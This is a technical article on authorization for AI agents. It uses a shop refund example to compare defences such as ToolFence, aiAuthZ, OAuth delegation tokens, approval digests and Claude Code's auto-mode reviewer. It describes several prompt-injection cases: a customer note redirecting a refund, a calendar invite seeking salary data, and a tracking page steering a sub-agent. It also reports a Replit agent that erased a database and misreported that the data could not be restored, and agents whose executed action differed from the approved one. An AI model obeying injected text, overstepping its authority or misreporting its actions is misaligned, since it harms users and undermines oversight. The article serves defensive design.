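Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In tests on Llama 3.3 70B that combined hostile tool results with poisoned memories, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0% without the checks on parameter values, so these checks provided most of the security. Removing the reviewer barely changed attack success but reduced task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

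In a further test, permissions that specified only the tool admitted about 89% of 285 unauthorised proposals. Adding the source of each value reduced this to 81%, adding the stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 1.8%. The small gain from checking sources reflects the choice of test cases. About four-fifths of the proposals were stopped only by the stage or use limits, and the researchers had deliberately added cases of both kinds.

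The five proposals that got through came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence treated the number as part of the user's own instructions. Neither ToolFence nor ROPE can detect that someone has deceived the user before the task begins.

ToolFence did worse against attacks spread over many steps. On part of AgentLAB, a benchmark for them, 20.1% to 38.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues reported no successful attacks against ROPE on AgentLAB, but they used different tasks and mostly different models, so we can't tell from these figures which system is stronger.

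### The subscription renewal

In the examples so far, the agent used a wrong or untrusted value. OpenAI's invoice agent is a harder case. It tries to renew a document-signing subscription, and the vendor and amount may both be permitted. No attacker is involved, but the agent's task did not include signing a contract.

ScopeGate would allow the payment if the vendor were on its list and the amount were below the ceiling. ROPE could allow it too if the vendor's account appeared in the company's own records. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a value with a trusted origin can still be used in a way the user didn't intend.

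ToolFence has a better chance of stopping the renewal. If the request compiles into payments for specific approved invoices, the renewal matches none of them and goes to the reviewer. The reviewer is instructed to reject calls that serve a goal the user did not request, but it does not see the vendor or the amount, so it may be unable to tell the renewal from a payment the task needs. If the original permission covers any payment to an approved vendor, the renewal could go ahead without review.

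*AGENTCAP* (2026) also checks the purpose of a call. The agent must declare an intent, and the policy lists the acceptable intents for each tool. This would block a payment that the agent openly described as a renewal, but it might not if the agent described the same payment as settling an invoice.

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats the agent's explanation as a set of claims to verify. The agent states the operation, the resources involved and the expected effect, and a server compares these with its own records of the user's request, the tool and the policy. The server denies the call if the records clearly contradict the explanation, and sends it for review if evidence is missing. Even a persuasive explanation can't give the agent authority it didn't already have.

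This would stop the renewal only if the server had a record that the task was limited to existing invoices and could distinguish paying an existing invoice from paying for a new contract. The evidence mainly shows that the software follows its specification. Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, 96 of them designed to contain a clear contradiction, and the software allowed none of those 96. In another test, based on AgentDojo, other controls had already kept all 12 attacks from running automatically, and the new check changed their status to denied.

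The company could also replace the agent's general payment function with a narrower tool, `pay_invoice`, which accepts only an invoice number and pays only if the invoice matches an existing purchase order. A renewal would then require a different tool, which the company could withhold or place behind an approval. OpenAI likewise recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments. The narrower tool makes capability gating more useful because the tool's definition includes the business purpose.

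### Facts outside the call

With a general payment tool, two calls can have the same vendor and amount even though one settles an existing debt and the other starts a contract. A rule based only on the tool and its parameters can't distinguish them. In AWS's policy system, for example, the only context available to a rule is the tool's input parameters. Such a rule can cap a single refund, but the parameters don't show whether the agent has already refunded the same order.

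A parameter can also refer to something different after the software has checked it. Lazer and colleagues tested this with a symbolic link, a file name that points to another file. The link pointed to a permitted report when the software approved it, and the researchers then redirected it to a private file. They found that relying on the earlier approval could let an agent read outside its permitted folder, even though the file name in the call had not changed.

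The refund has a similar weakness. The value `card_on_file` is a label, and the payment software looks up the actual card when it runs the refund. If someone replaces the customer's stored card after the check, the same approved call sends $180 to the new card. The payment software could prevent this by checking the card again just before it pays. Even then, the tool and parameters would not show whether Dana had the authority to request the refund.

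## On whose authority the agent acts

An action's principal, the party whose authority it uses, can be hard to identify. The refund for order 4417, for example, involves four parties, and software often records only one of them.

| Party | In the refund example | What the party contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The person who asks | Dana | The request, and permission to refund customers |
| The organisation that deploys the agent | The shop | The refund policy and the tools |
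| The agent instance | The session handling Dana's request | The choice of tool and parameters |
| The service account | `support-bot`, an account at the payment service | The credential that the payment service accepts |

If every employee's requests go through `support-bot`, the payment service can't distinguish Dana's refund request from a trainee's. The service account also usually has broader permissions than any one employee, because it has to serve them all. The four parties have different limits too. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a user may ask for something the organisation prohibits, and the organisation may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use. The agent should therefore do only what both Dana's permissions and the shop's policy allow.

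An agent can make a call with a valid credential even when the organisation can't trace that call to the person whose task it served. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", for a program misled into using its authority for someone who lacks it, comes from a story that Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes as "nearly true". It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

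1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX.
2. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in that directory. To make this possible, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.
3. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
4. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it as the file for debugging output.
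5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found that the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user who ran it and some from its own permission to write in SYSX, and it could not specify which it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added that permission.

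An injected refund follows the same steps.

| At Tymshare | At the shop |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The user who supplies the name BILL | The customer who writes the delivery note |
| Permission to write anywhere in SYSX | The service account's permission to issue refunds |
| BILL, given as the file for debugging output | A stranger's card, given as the refund's destination |
| The operating system checks the compiler's permission | The payment service checks the service account's permission |
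| The company loses its billing records | The stranger receives $180 |

The comparison is imperfect. The user at Tymshare ran the compiler directly, while the customer only leaves text for an agent that Dana runs. The compiler also followed fixed code, so programmers could in principle have examined every place where it wrote a file. An agent's model chooses each action based on whatever text it has read.

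Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the company also had kinds of permission other than file access. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

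The shop could likewise replace the agent's general refund credential with a capability for one refund of order 4417 to the card on file. A hostile note then couldn't send the money elsewhere. Surapani and colleagues argue that confused deputies can't arise in a system built entirely this way, although they found no agent framework built like this. Their claim seems too strong for an agent that holds several capabilities. The compiler's programmers decided which capability to use for each output, but a language model would make that choice after reading the customer's note. The note could lead an agent with capabilities for two refunds to use the wrong one.

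### Prompt injection as an authorization failure

Surapani and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem. The agent is allowed to read the customer's note, but the customer isn't entitled to give it orders. If the agent follows instructions in the note, it lets the customer act with Dana's authority. On this view, the potential damage depends on what the agent can do at that moment, however crude or clever the text is.

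They illustrate this with a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and then send an email. The enforcement point denies both calls without having to identify the text as hostile, because the user authorized the agent only to read the calendar and because the request came from untrusted text.

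This is a worked example, not an experiment, and it is an easy case because the task required neither tool. If the user had asked the assistant to email the summary to a client, the task would have required sending email, and the enforcement point would have had to check the recipient and the contents.

Describing injection as an authorization failure also leaves out harm that involves no unauthorized call, such as an urgent message missing from a summary. It doesn't explain why models obey injected text or how often they do, either. That still matters because real permissions are usually broader than the task requires, and a model that resists more injections makes fewer bad calls that the permissions have to block. Surapani and colleagues accept this and treat training and filtering as useful additions to a check outside the model.

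### Five layers and two graphs

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties to an action in a principal hierarchy with five layers.

| Layer | Who or what it contains | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human users, and people whose data is involved | Dana and the customer |
| 1 | The operator, which deploys the agent | The shop |
| 2 | The orchestrator, the main agent that plans the task | The support agent |
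| 3 | Sub-agents, to which the orchestrator gives parts of the task | An agent that checks whether a parcel came back |
| 4 | Tool endpoints, the systems that carry out calls | The payment service and the order database |

The service account has no layer of its own, since the operator issues the credentials.

The survey then distinguishes the *delegation graph*, which records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the *provenance graph*, which records where content came from and where it can go. The order database appears in both, because the agent needs authority to read it and because it supplies the customer's note.

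A decision about a call should use both graphs. For the injected refund, the delegation graph shows that Dana may issue refunds and has asked the agent to handle this order, so the call would look legitimate from that graph alone. The provenance graph shows that the card number came from the customer's note.

Authority may only shrink as it moves through the delegation graph. If *S*ᵢ is the set of actions open to the *i*-th party in the chain, the rule is:

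*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ … ⊇ *S*ₙ

Security engineers call this attenuation. A party can pass on all or part of its authority, but never more than it received.

In the hierarchy, authority comes from the human user, which suits a personal assistant better than an employee's tool. Dana can issue refunds only because the shop allows it, so authority passes from the shop to Dana and then to the agent. The rule works equally well when authority starts with the shop.

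### A different requester in a shared channel

Suppose Dana's team gives the agent instructions in a shared chat channel. Lee, a warehouse worker with no permission to issue refunds, writes that Dana wants order 4417 refunded. The agent calls `issue_refund` with the correct order, the correct amount and the card on file. Dana's own request would have produced an identical call, so checking the tool and its parameters would not reveal that the request came from Lee. If Dana opened the session, the log may record Dana as the requester.

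Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, presents a gateway that addresses this problem. It runs on a separate machine, where the agent can neither read nor change the policy, and ties each call to an authenticated user:

1. The user's software signs every message with that user's secret key. The signature covers the user's identity, the session, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the message, the time, and a random number that the software uses only once.
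2. The gateway verifies the signature. By default it rejects a message whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds out, and it rejects any random number it has already seen. This prevents an attacker from recording a message and sending it again.
3. The gateway assigns the session to the first user it verifies and rejects messages from anyone else in that session. It treats the latest verified message as the active one.
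4. The harness attaches the active message's identifier to each tool call. The gateway looks up the sender and checks that person's role, then the parameters and the number of recent calls.

Lee would need a separate session with a signature that identifies Lee. The gateway would deny the refund regardless of what the message said about Dana.

Kodathala acknowledges that identity binding does not constrain an injection that acts under the current user's own authority. If Dana asks the agent to deal with outstanding requests in the channel, the agent reads Lee's message during Dana's session, and the refund has Dana's authority. The gateway confirms that Dana recently sent a message, but not that the message asked for this refund.

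### How well aiAuthZ worked

The design responds to *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, chat, files and a command line. Kodathala classifies seven of its 11 case studies as failures of identity or authorization, and two more as resource exhaustion. These nine cases are the only test that isolates the effect of verifying who is asking.

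| Configuration | Cases blocked, out of nine |
|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, with signed identity and parameter rules | 9 |
| Parameter rules without signed identity | 4 |
| Delegation tokens without parameter rules | 0 |

In the five cases that parameter rules missed, an impostor asked for something the owner could legitimately do. A policy that didn't check who was asking had to allow the action for everyone or forbid it for everyone. The comparison is less informative about rival products, because Kodathala wrote simplified versions of two published designs instead of running the originals, and the delegation design assumes that a separate policy engine will check the calls.

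A larger test ran 15 models through eight attack scenarios, five times each. A model counted as attempting an attack if it made the dangerous call in any of the five runs. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each. The gateway blocked every attempt and added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. But, as Kodathala also points out, it was bound to block them, because the test identified the requester as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners.

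On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway used a list of known payees to block all seven calls that would have served the attacker. Identity binding could not help because the injection acted within the legitimate user's session. The list also blocked a genuine payment to a new payee, which reduced task completion when there was no attack from 100% to 80% for both models. No attack had fully succeeded against either model even without a defence, so the gateway made these agents less useful without lowering the measured attack success rate.

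The gateway protects only the calls that reach it. In tests with two agent harnesses, Kodathala found that when the harness's own command-line, file and web tools stayed on, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. The shop would have to disable such tools, or keep all credentials on the gateway so that calls bypassing it have none to use. The signatures also have limited value as evidence in a dispute, because the gateway holds a copy of each user's key and could forge a message. An outsider therefore has to trust whoever runs the gateway.

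### A sub-agent with too much authority

Now suppose Dana does ask for the refund, and the support agent must first check whether the parcel came back. It gives that check to a sub-agent, which reads the carrier's tracking page. The harness starts the sub-agent with the support agent's credential, which allows refunds. The page contains hostile instructions to refund a different order, and the sub-agent issues that refund.

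Verifying Dana's identity would not stop this refund, because Dana did start the task. The fault is that a task requiring only one lookup came with the power to pay money. Attenuation would have narrowed the authority at each step.

| Party | Authority under attenuation |
|---|---|
| Dana | Read orders and returns, and refund up to $200 per order |
| Support agent | Read order 4417 and its return status, and refund $180 to its card |
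| Sub-agent | Read the return status of order 4417 |

The sub-agent's call would then fail even if the hostile text completely fooled it. Some existing credentials support this narrowing. Biscuit tokens, for example, let each holder add restrictions that can only reduce what the token permits. But the receiving service must be able to interpret those restrictions, and different companies' systems have no common vocabulary for them. Someone must also translate a request such as "check whether the parcel came back" into exact limits.

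Surapani and colleagues found that two common arrangements do not narrow authority when one agent hands work to another. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform, a sub-agent runs with the permissions that the operator assigned to a role, not with a reduced share of the user's authority. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules cover the connection between a client and a server, and provide no way to narrow authority between agents.

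### Tokens that identify both user and agent

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorization server issues the software a token, which the software presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how software can trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet technical standards, issued it in January 2020.

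The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only Dana, and the payment service can't tell the agent's requests from Dana's. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity. The harness sends the authorization server one token for Dana and another for the agent, and the server can return a token that identifies both. Its main contents might be:

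```json
{
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds",
  "act": {
    "sub": "support-agent"
  }
}
```

The `aud` field identifies the service that should accept the token, `sub` identifies the person the agent acts for, and `act` identifies the agent. A related field, `may_act`, identifies who may act for the person named in a token, so that the server can refuse other programs.

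If the support agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent becomes the current actor and the support agent's entry is nested inside the sub-agent's. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and forbid services from using them in access decisions. The payment service can therefore read the chain but can't refuse a refund because of an earlier actor in it. It depends on the authorization server having issued a narrower token at each exchange, which the standard permits but does not require.

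The token also leaves out the task. It establishes that the agent may issue refunds for Dana, but not that Dana asked for this one. Several IETF drafts address these gaps:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token.
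- Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, add a signed record of what the user saw and confirmed. When one agent delegates to another, a signed chain lets a service check that the authority did not grow.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several OAuth extensions. Their token identifies the user as subject and the agent as actor, and includes a policy with conditions such as a maximum amount.
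- Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, aim to give agents independent identities. WIMSE is an IETF working group on identities for software that runs across several systems.
- Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, define no new protocol. They explain how to apply existing WIMSE and OAuth standards to agents and identify what is missing.

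| Draft | Status |
|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by the WIMSE working group, which continues it under a new name |
| Liu and colleagues, integration framework | Individual draft of July 2026, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Draft of June 2026, expires 17 December 2026 |
| McGuinness | Draft of April 2026, expiry date 1 November 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues, operation authorization | Draft of March 2026, expiry date 17 September 2026 |
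| Ni and Liu | Draft of February 2026, expiry date 1 September 2026 |

None of these is a standard. Each version of an IETF draft expires within six months unless its authors update it, so an expiry date doesn't show that they abandoned the idea. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to develop it but may not have settled its contents. In IETF (2026) minutes from a June WIMSE meeting, one participant reported that companies using the Model Context Protocol constantly ask how to authenticate agents. Another questioned whether WIMSE's standards were enough for calling tools or OAuth was also needed.

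### Agents that run with no user present

Suppose the support agent also runs every night and refunds parcels that the warehouse has marked as returned. Nobody sends a message to start the run, so there is no requester to authenticate.

The shop could let the agent keep acting for Dana, who set up the schedule. Jones and colleagues support this with a refresh token, which lets software obtain new access when the user is no longer present. But Dana has not seen that night's refunds and may have moved to another position since. The shop could instead give the scheduled job its own identity, for which aiAuthZ has a "system" role. The log would then correctly record an automated run, although a valid signature would prove only that some program had the job's key.

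An agent could be a principal in its own right, with an identity separate from Dana's. The shop could then tell the agent's actions from Dana's, and could restrict or disable the agent without affecting Dana's account. Surapani and colleagues count agents as principals in this sense, but still want every action traceable to a person who delegated the authority for it.

Giving the agent permanent permissions of its own is riskier because it recreates the compiler's problem. The agent would have Dana's authority during Dana's tasks and its own authority all the time, and a customer's note could lead it to use whichever was broader. The nightly job needs some standing permission, but the shop can put it in a credential that only the job can use. The credential could cover only refunds of up to $100, the most the shop's policy allows without approval, on orders the warehouse has scanned as returned.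 The shop should also make a named employee responsible for the job, so that someone can answer to customers and auditors for mistaken refunds.

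## What was approved, and by whom

Dana has permission to request refunds, but version 12 of the shop's policy also requires an approval for any refund above $100. An approval is a recorded decision, by someone other than the agent, to allow one specified action. People and software often accept something weaker instead.

| Weaker substitute | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | A rule lets the agent issue any refund up to $100 | Nobody has considered this particular refund |
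| Consent at setup | An administrator connects the agent to the payment service | Nobody has decided which of the service's operations the agent may use, or when |
| The agent's own statement | The agent reports that a supervisor agreed | The supervisor has left no record |

An agent's statement is weak evidence because the agent may be mistaken or repeating an attacker's claim. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* gives an example from July 2025, when an agent on the programming platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze. The agent then wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored.

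The person who makes a request can also be the one who approves it. A developer who uses a coding agent, for example, normally answers its permission prompts. This arrangement can catch the agent's mistakes, but it would not protect a shop from an employee who requests and approves refunds for a friend. For that protection, the shop's policy must require a second person to approve refunds.

### The contents of an approval

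Suppose the customer returned only part of order 4417. At 10:02 Morgan, a supervisor, approves a $120 refund. A valid record of that approval would contain at least six things.

| Content | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `issue_refund` | Using the approval for a different tool |
| Parameter values | Order 4417, $120 | Changing the order or the amount |
| Target | The customer's original card | Sending the money elsewhere |
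| Requester | Dana, through the support agent | Using the approval for someone else's task |
| Approver | Morgan | Accepting a decision from the agent or from an employee without the power to approve |
| Expiry | 10:17 | Using an old approval |

UT Austin's lecture adds a single-use random number, like the one in aiAuthZ's signed messages. Without it, the agent could submit the $120 refund twice before 10:17, and both calls would match the approval. The lecture also adds preconditions, which are facts that must still hold when the action runs. For the refund, one would be that nobody has already refunded the returned items.

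### A $120 approval and a $180 refund

Suppose the agent submits a refund of $180, the price of the whole order. If the shop had recorded only "refund for order 4417 approved", the payment would go through, because the order and card are correct, the amount is below the $200 ceiling, and an approval exists.

The shop can prevent this by tying the approval to a digest, or hash, of the exact operation. With a secure method, nobody can feasibly find two different operations that have the same digest. The check would work as follows:

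1. Before asking for approval, software outside the model writes the proposed operation in a fixed format, with the tool, order, amount, card and requester.
2. The software shows Morgan these details and computes their digest, for example `7c1e` (real digests are much longer).
3. Morgan approves. The software stores the digest with Morgan's verified identity, the expiry time and the single-use number.
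4. The agent calls `issue_refund` for $180. The payment service holds the call, writes it in the same format and computes a new digest, `b04a`.
5. The digests differ, so the payment service refuses the call. A refund of $180 would need a new approval.

If *a* is the operation about to run, *h* the stored digest and *H* the function that computes digests, the payment service runs *a* only when:

*H*(*a*) = *h* ∧ now < expiry ∧ number unused ∧ preconditions hold

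The service has to make this check at execution, because things can change after Morgan's decision. The digest should also cover the actual card, because a digest of the label `card_on_file` would stay the same if someone replaced the stored card.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system in which an approval becomes invalid if the target, a value or the relevant state changes. The system also marks the approval as used before the first step that has an effect, so two simultaneous attempts can't both rely on it.

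A digest does not help if the approver reads a misleading description. If the agent wrote the prompt, it could tell Morgan that the refund was $120 when the operation was for $180, and the digest would match the $180 refund. To prevent this in coding agents, a researcher named Weng has proposed a separate program that displays the real action and ties the approval to it, according to *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026). Other studies from 2026 found agent systems that executed a different action from the one approved.

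### Dynamic linking in European payments

European payment law has required a similar check for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* governs how payment providers confirm that a payer has agreed to an electronic payment. The payer proves their identity, for example with a password and a phone, and this generates an authentication code. For remote payments, the regulation requires *dynamic linking*, which ties the code to one amount and one payee.

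Article 5, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, sets four requirements:

- The payer must know the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The code that the provider accepts must correspond to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

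If malicious software changes a €120 payment to €180, or replaces the payee, the code no longer works. The article also requires providers to protect the information they display to the payer, which addresses the misleading prompt. The regulation does not prescribe a technology, but it mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as options.

When nobody knows the final amount in advance, the code covers the maximum the payer accepted. Morgan could similarly approve a refund of up to $120 while the warehouse inspects the parcel. When a payer approves a batch, the code covers the total and the specified payees. The shop would need a stricter rule for batches, because an agent could move money from one listed customer to another without changing the total.

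Many actions also need more detail than an amount and payee. If a customer has two orders, an approval that specifies only $120 and the customer's card could result in a refund for the wrong order. Dynamic linking does not protect a payer whom a fraudster has persuaded to approve a payment to the wrong account.

The EU is replacing the law behind the regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the new payment rules on 29 October 2026, but the rules had not become law by 2 November.

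### How often people approve

Tying an approval to the exact operation does little good if the approver doesn't consider the operation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. A controlled experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

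That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after repeated requests. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study when it replaced manual prompts as the default for most of its plans.

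Many developers avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorizes whatever code the file contains.

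People seem more willing to refuse when they can judge what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections may concern the quality of the plan rather than its safety. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about a plan. But a plan such as "refund the customers who returned their parcels" doesn't specify the amounts or cards, so approving it can't replace approving a particular refund.

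*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

| Who decided when to ask | Average prompts per person | Out-of-task actions approved when asked | Out-of-task actions blocked overall |
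|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asked about every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A second model | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The user, through standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The second model sent all seven out-of-task actions to the participants, who still approved nearly half of them. Participants who wrote their own rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. Yan added people to that group after the random assignment ended, so the comparison with the other two groups is less reliable. Approving an extra action is not always a mistake, because a user can decide to widen the task. Nearly everyone, for example, let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

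### Asking less often

One response to fatigue is to request approval only for actions that are irreversible or could do serious damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking forbidden actions first, then allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. Under the rules in UT Austin's lecture, agents can read files and make local, reversible edits without asking. They need exact approval for actions such as sending email or publishing grades, and the lecture suggests two approvers for destructive actions.

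European payment law similarly exempts small contactless payments from full authentication, but it limits how many can be made in a row or their combined value. The shop's $100 threshold has no such limit. The shop could add one by requiring approval once the agent has issued, say, five refunds or $300 in total since the last approval. The European Commission also expects payment providers that use exemptions to monitor their fraud rates. Doing the same would give the shop a way to tell whether its threshold was too high.

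Evidence is mixed on whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused less often as prompts accumulated. In Yan's study, the two groups with fewer prompts approved a larger share of the out-of-task actions they saw, but 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue.

Too few checks can also waste time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with checkpoints placed to minimise the expected completion time. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred the checkpoints, which reduced completion time by 13.5%. The study tested how well people caught and repaired an agent's errors, so it provides little evidence about whether they would refuse an unauthorised action.

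A more serious objection to thresholds is that a reviewer often can't see an action's full consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look correct.

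The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
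| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from reorganising it is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Reviewers at work would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and might be less alert.

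These results support requiring approval only above a threshold, but the threshold shouldn't depend only on how serious an action looks. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals would take 55 minutes and ten would take less than six, so asking less often leaves time for a proper review. But software that checks only the name `report.csv` could also classify the email as low-risk and never request approval. It is safer to classify each type of action by the worst it could do, which would put sending any file outside the company above the threshold. The reviewer should then see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, as OpenAI recommends.

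### Approval by rule or by a second model

Organisations can also automate the decision. An operator can write a rule that specifies in advance which actions need a person's approval. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that scans the code an agent has written for calls to listed tools. If it finds one, it pauses the agent until a person approves, or approves automatically if the operator has chosen that setting. In a demonstration, the system paused an agent that was about to delete a database. The rule is predictable, but it depends on which tool the code calls, so by itself it would treat a $5 refund and a $180 refund alike.

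A second model that reviews an agent's actions can consider more of the context. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and automated reviewers that gave them little transparency or control.

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of such a reviewer. As Anthropic described it in March, the process had four steps:

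1. Fixed rules allow actions that only read files, and edits inside the current project.
2. A model makes a quick decision about each remaining action and tends towards blocking it.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the model reasons about the action at greater length.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

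The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool results, which might contain hostile instructions, but then the reviewer can't verify values that came from those results. A similar reviewer at the shop would see Dana's request and the proposed refund, but not the return record showing that the customer was owed only $120.

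In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A digest prevents this kind of error by requiring consent to the exact operation.

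Auto mode did much better than people in the August experiment, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

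OpenAI's guide separates enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a model that recommends sending a decision to a person. It warns against relying only on advisory checks to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. Auto mode falls between the two because it blocks actions but relies on a model's judgement to decide which ones.

The shop could use both kinds of control. The payment service would refuse any refund above $100 without a matching approval from an authorized person, even if a second model judged the refund safe. That model could examine smaller refunds and send suspicious ones to Morgan.

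## Which policy version applied, and how long the authority lasted

An approval can match an action exactly and still be out of date, because the rules, the facts or the permissions of the people involved can change between when someone makes the decision and when software relies on it. Security engineers call this the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. In a typical example, Lazer and colleagues redirected a symbolic link after the software had approved it.

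In ordinary software, the gap between the check and the action often lasts a fraction of a second. It can be much longer with agents, which may wait minutes for an approver or days for a parcel to reach the warehouse. The surest remedy is to make the check and the action a single step, so that nothing can change between them. The payment service could do this for the refund ceiling by reading the ceiling and recording the payment in one database transaction. It can't do this for a person's approval, because the approval always comes before the payment.

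### A ceiling that drops after the approval

Suppose the customer returned everything in order 4417, so the correct refund is the full $180.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Morgan approves the refund under version 12, which has a $200 ceiling |
| 10:05 | Version 13 takes effect and lowers the ceiling to $150 |
| 10:09 | The agent calls `issue_refund` for $180 |
| 10:17 | The approval expires |

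At 10:09 the approval is unexpired and unused, and its digest matches the call. The shop could apply any of three rules.

| Rule | Result at 10:09 | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour version 12 | The refund goes through | People can rely on a decision already made | An urgent restriction takes effect late |
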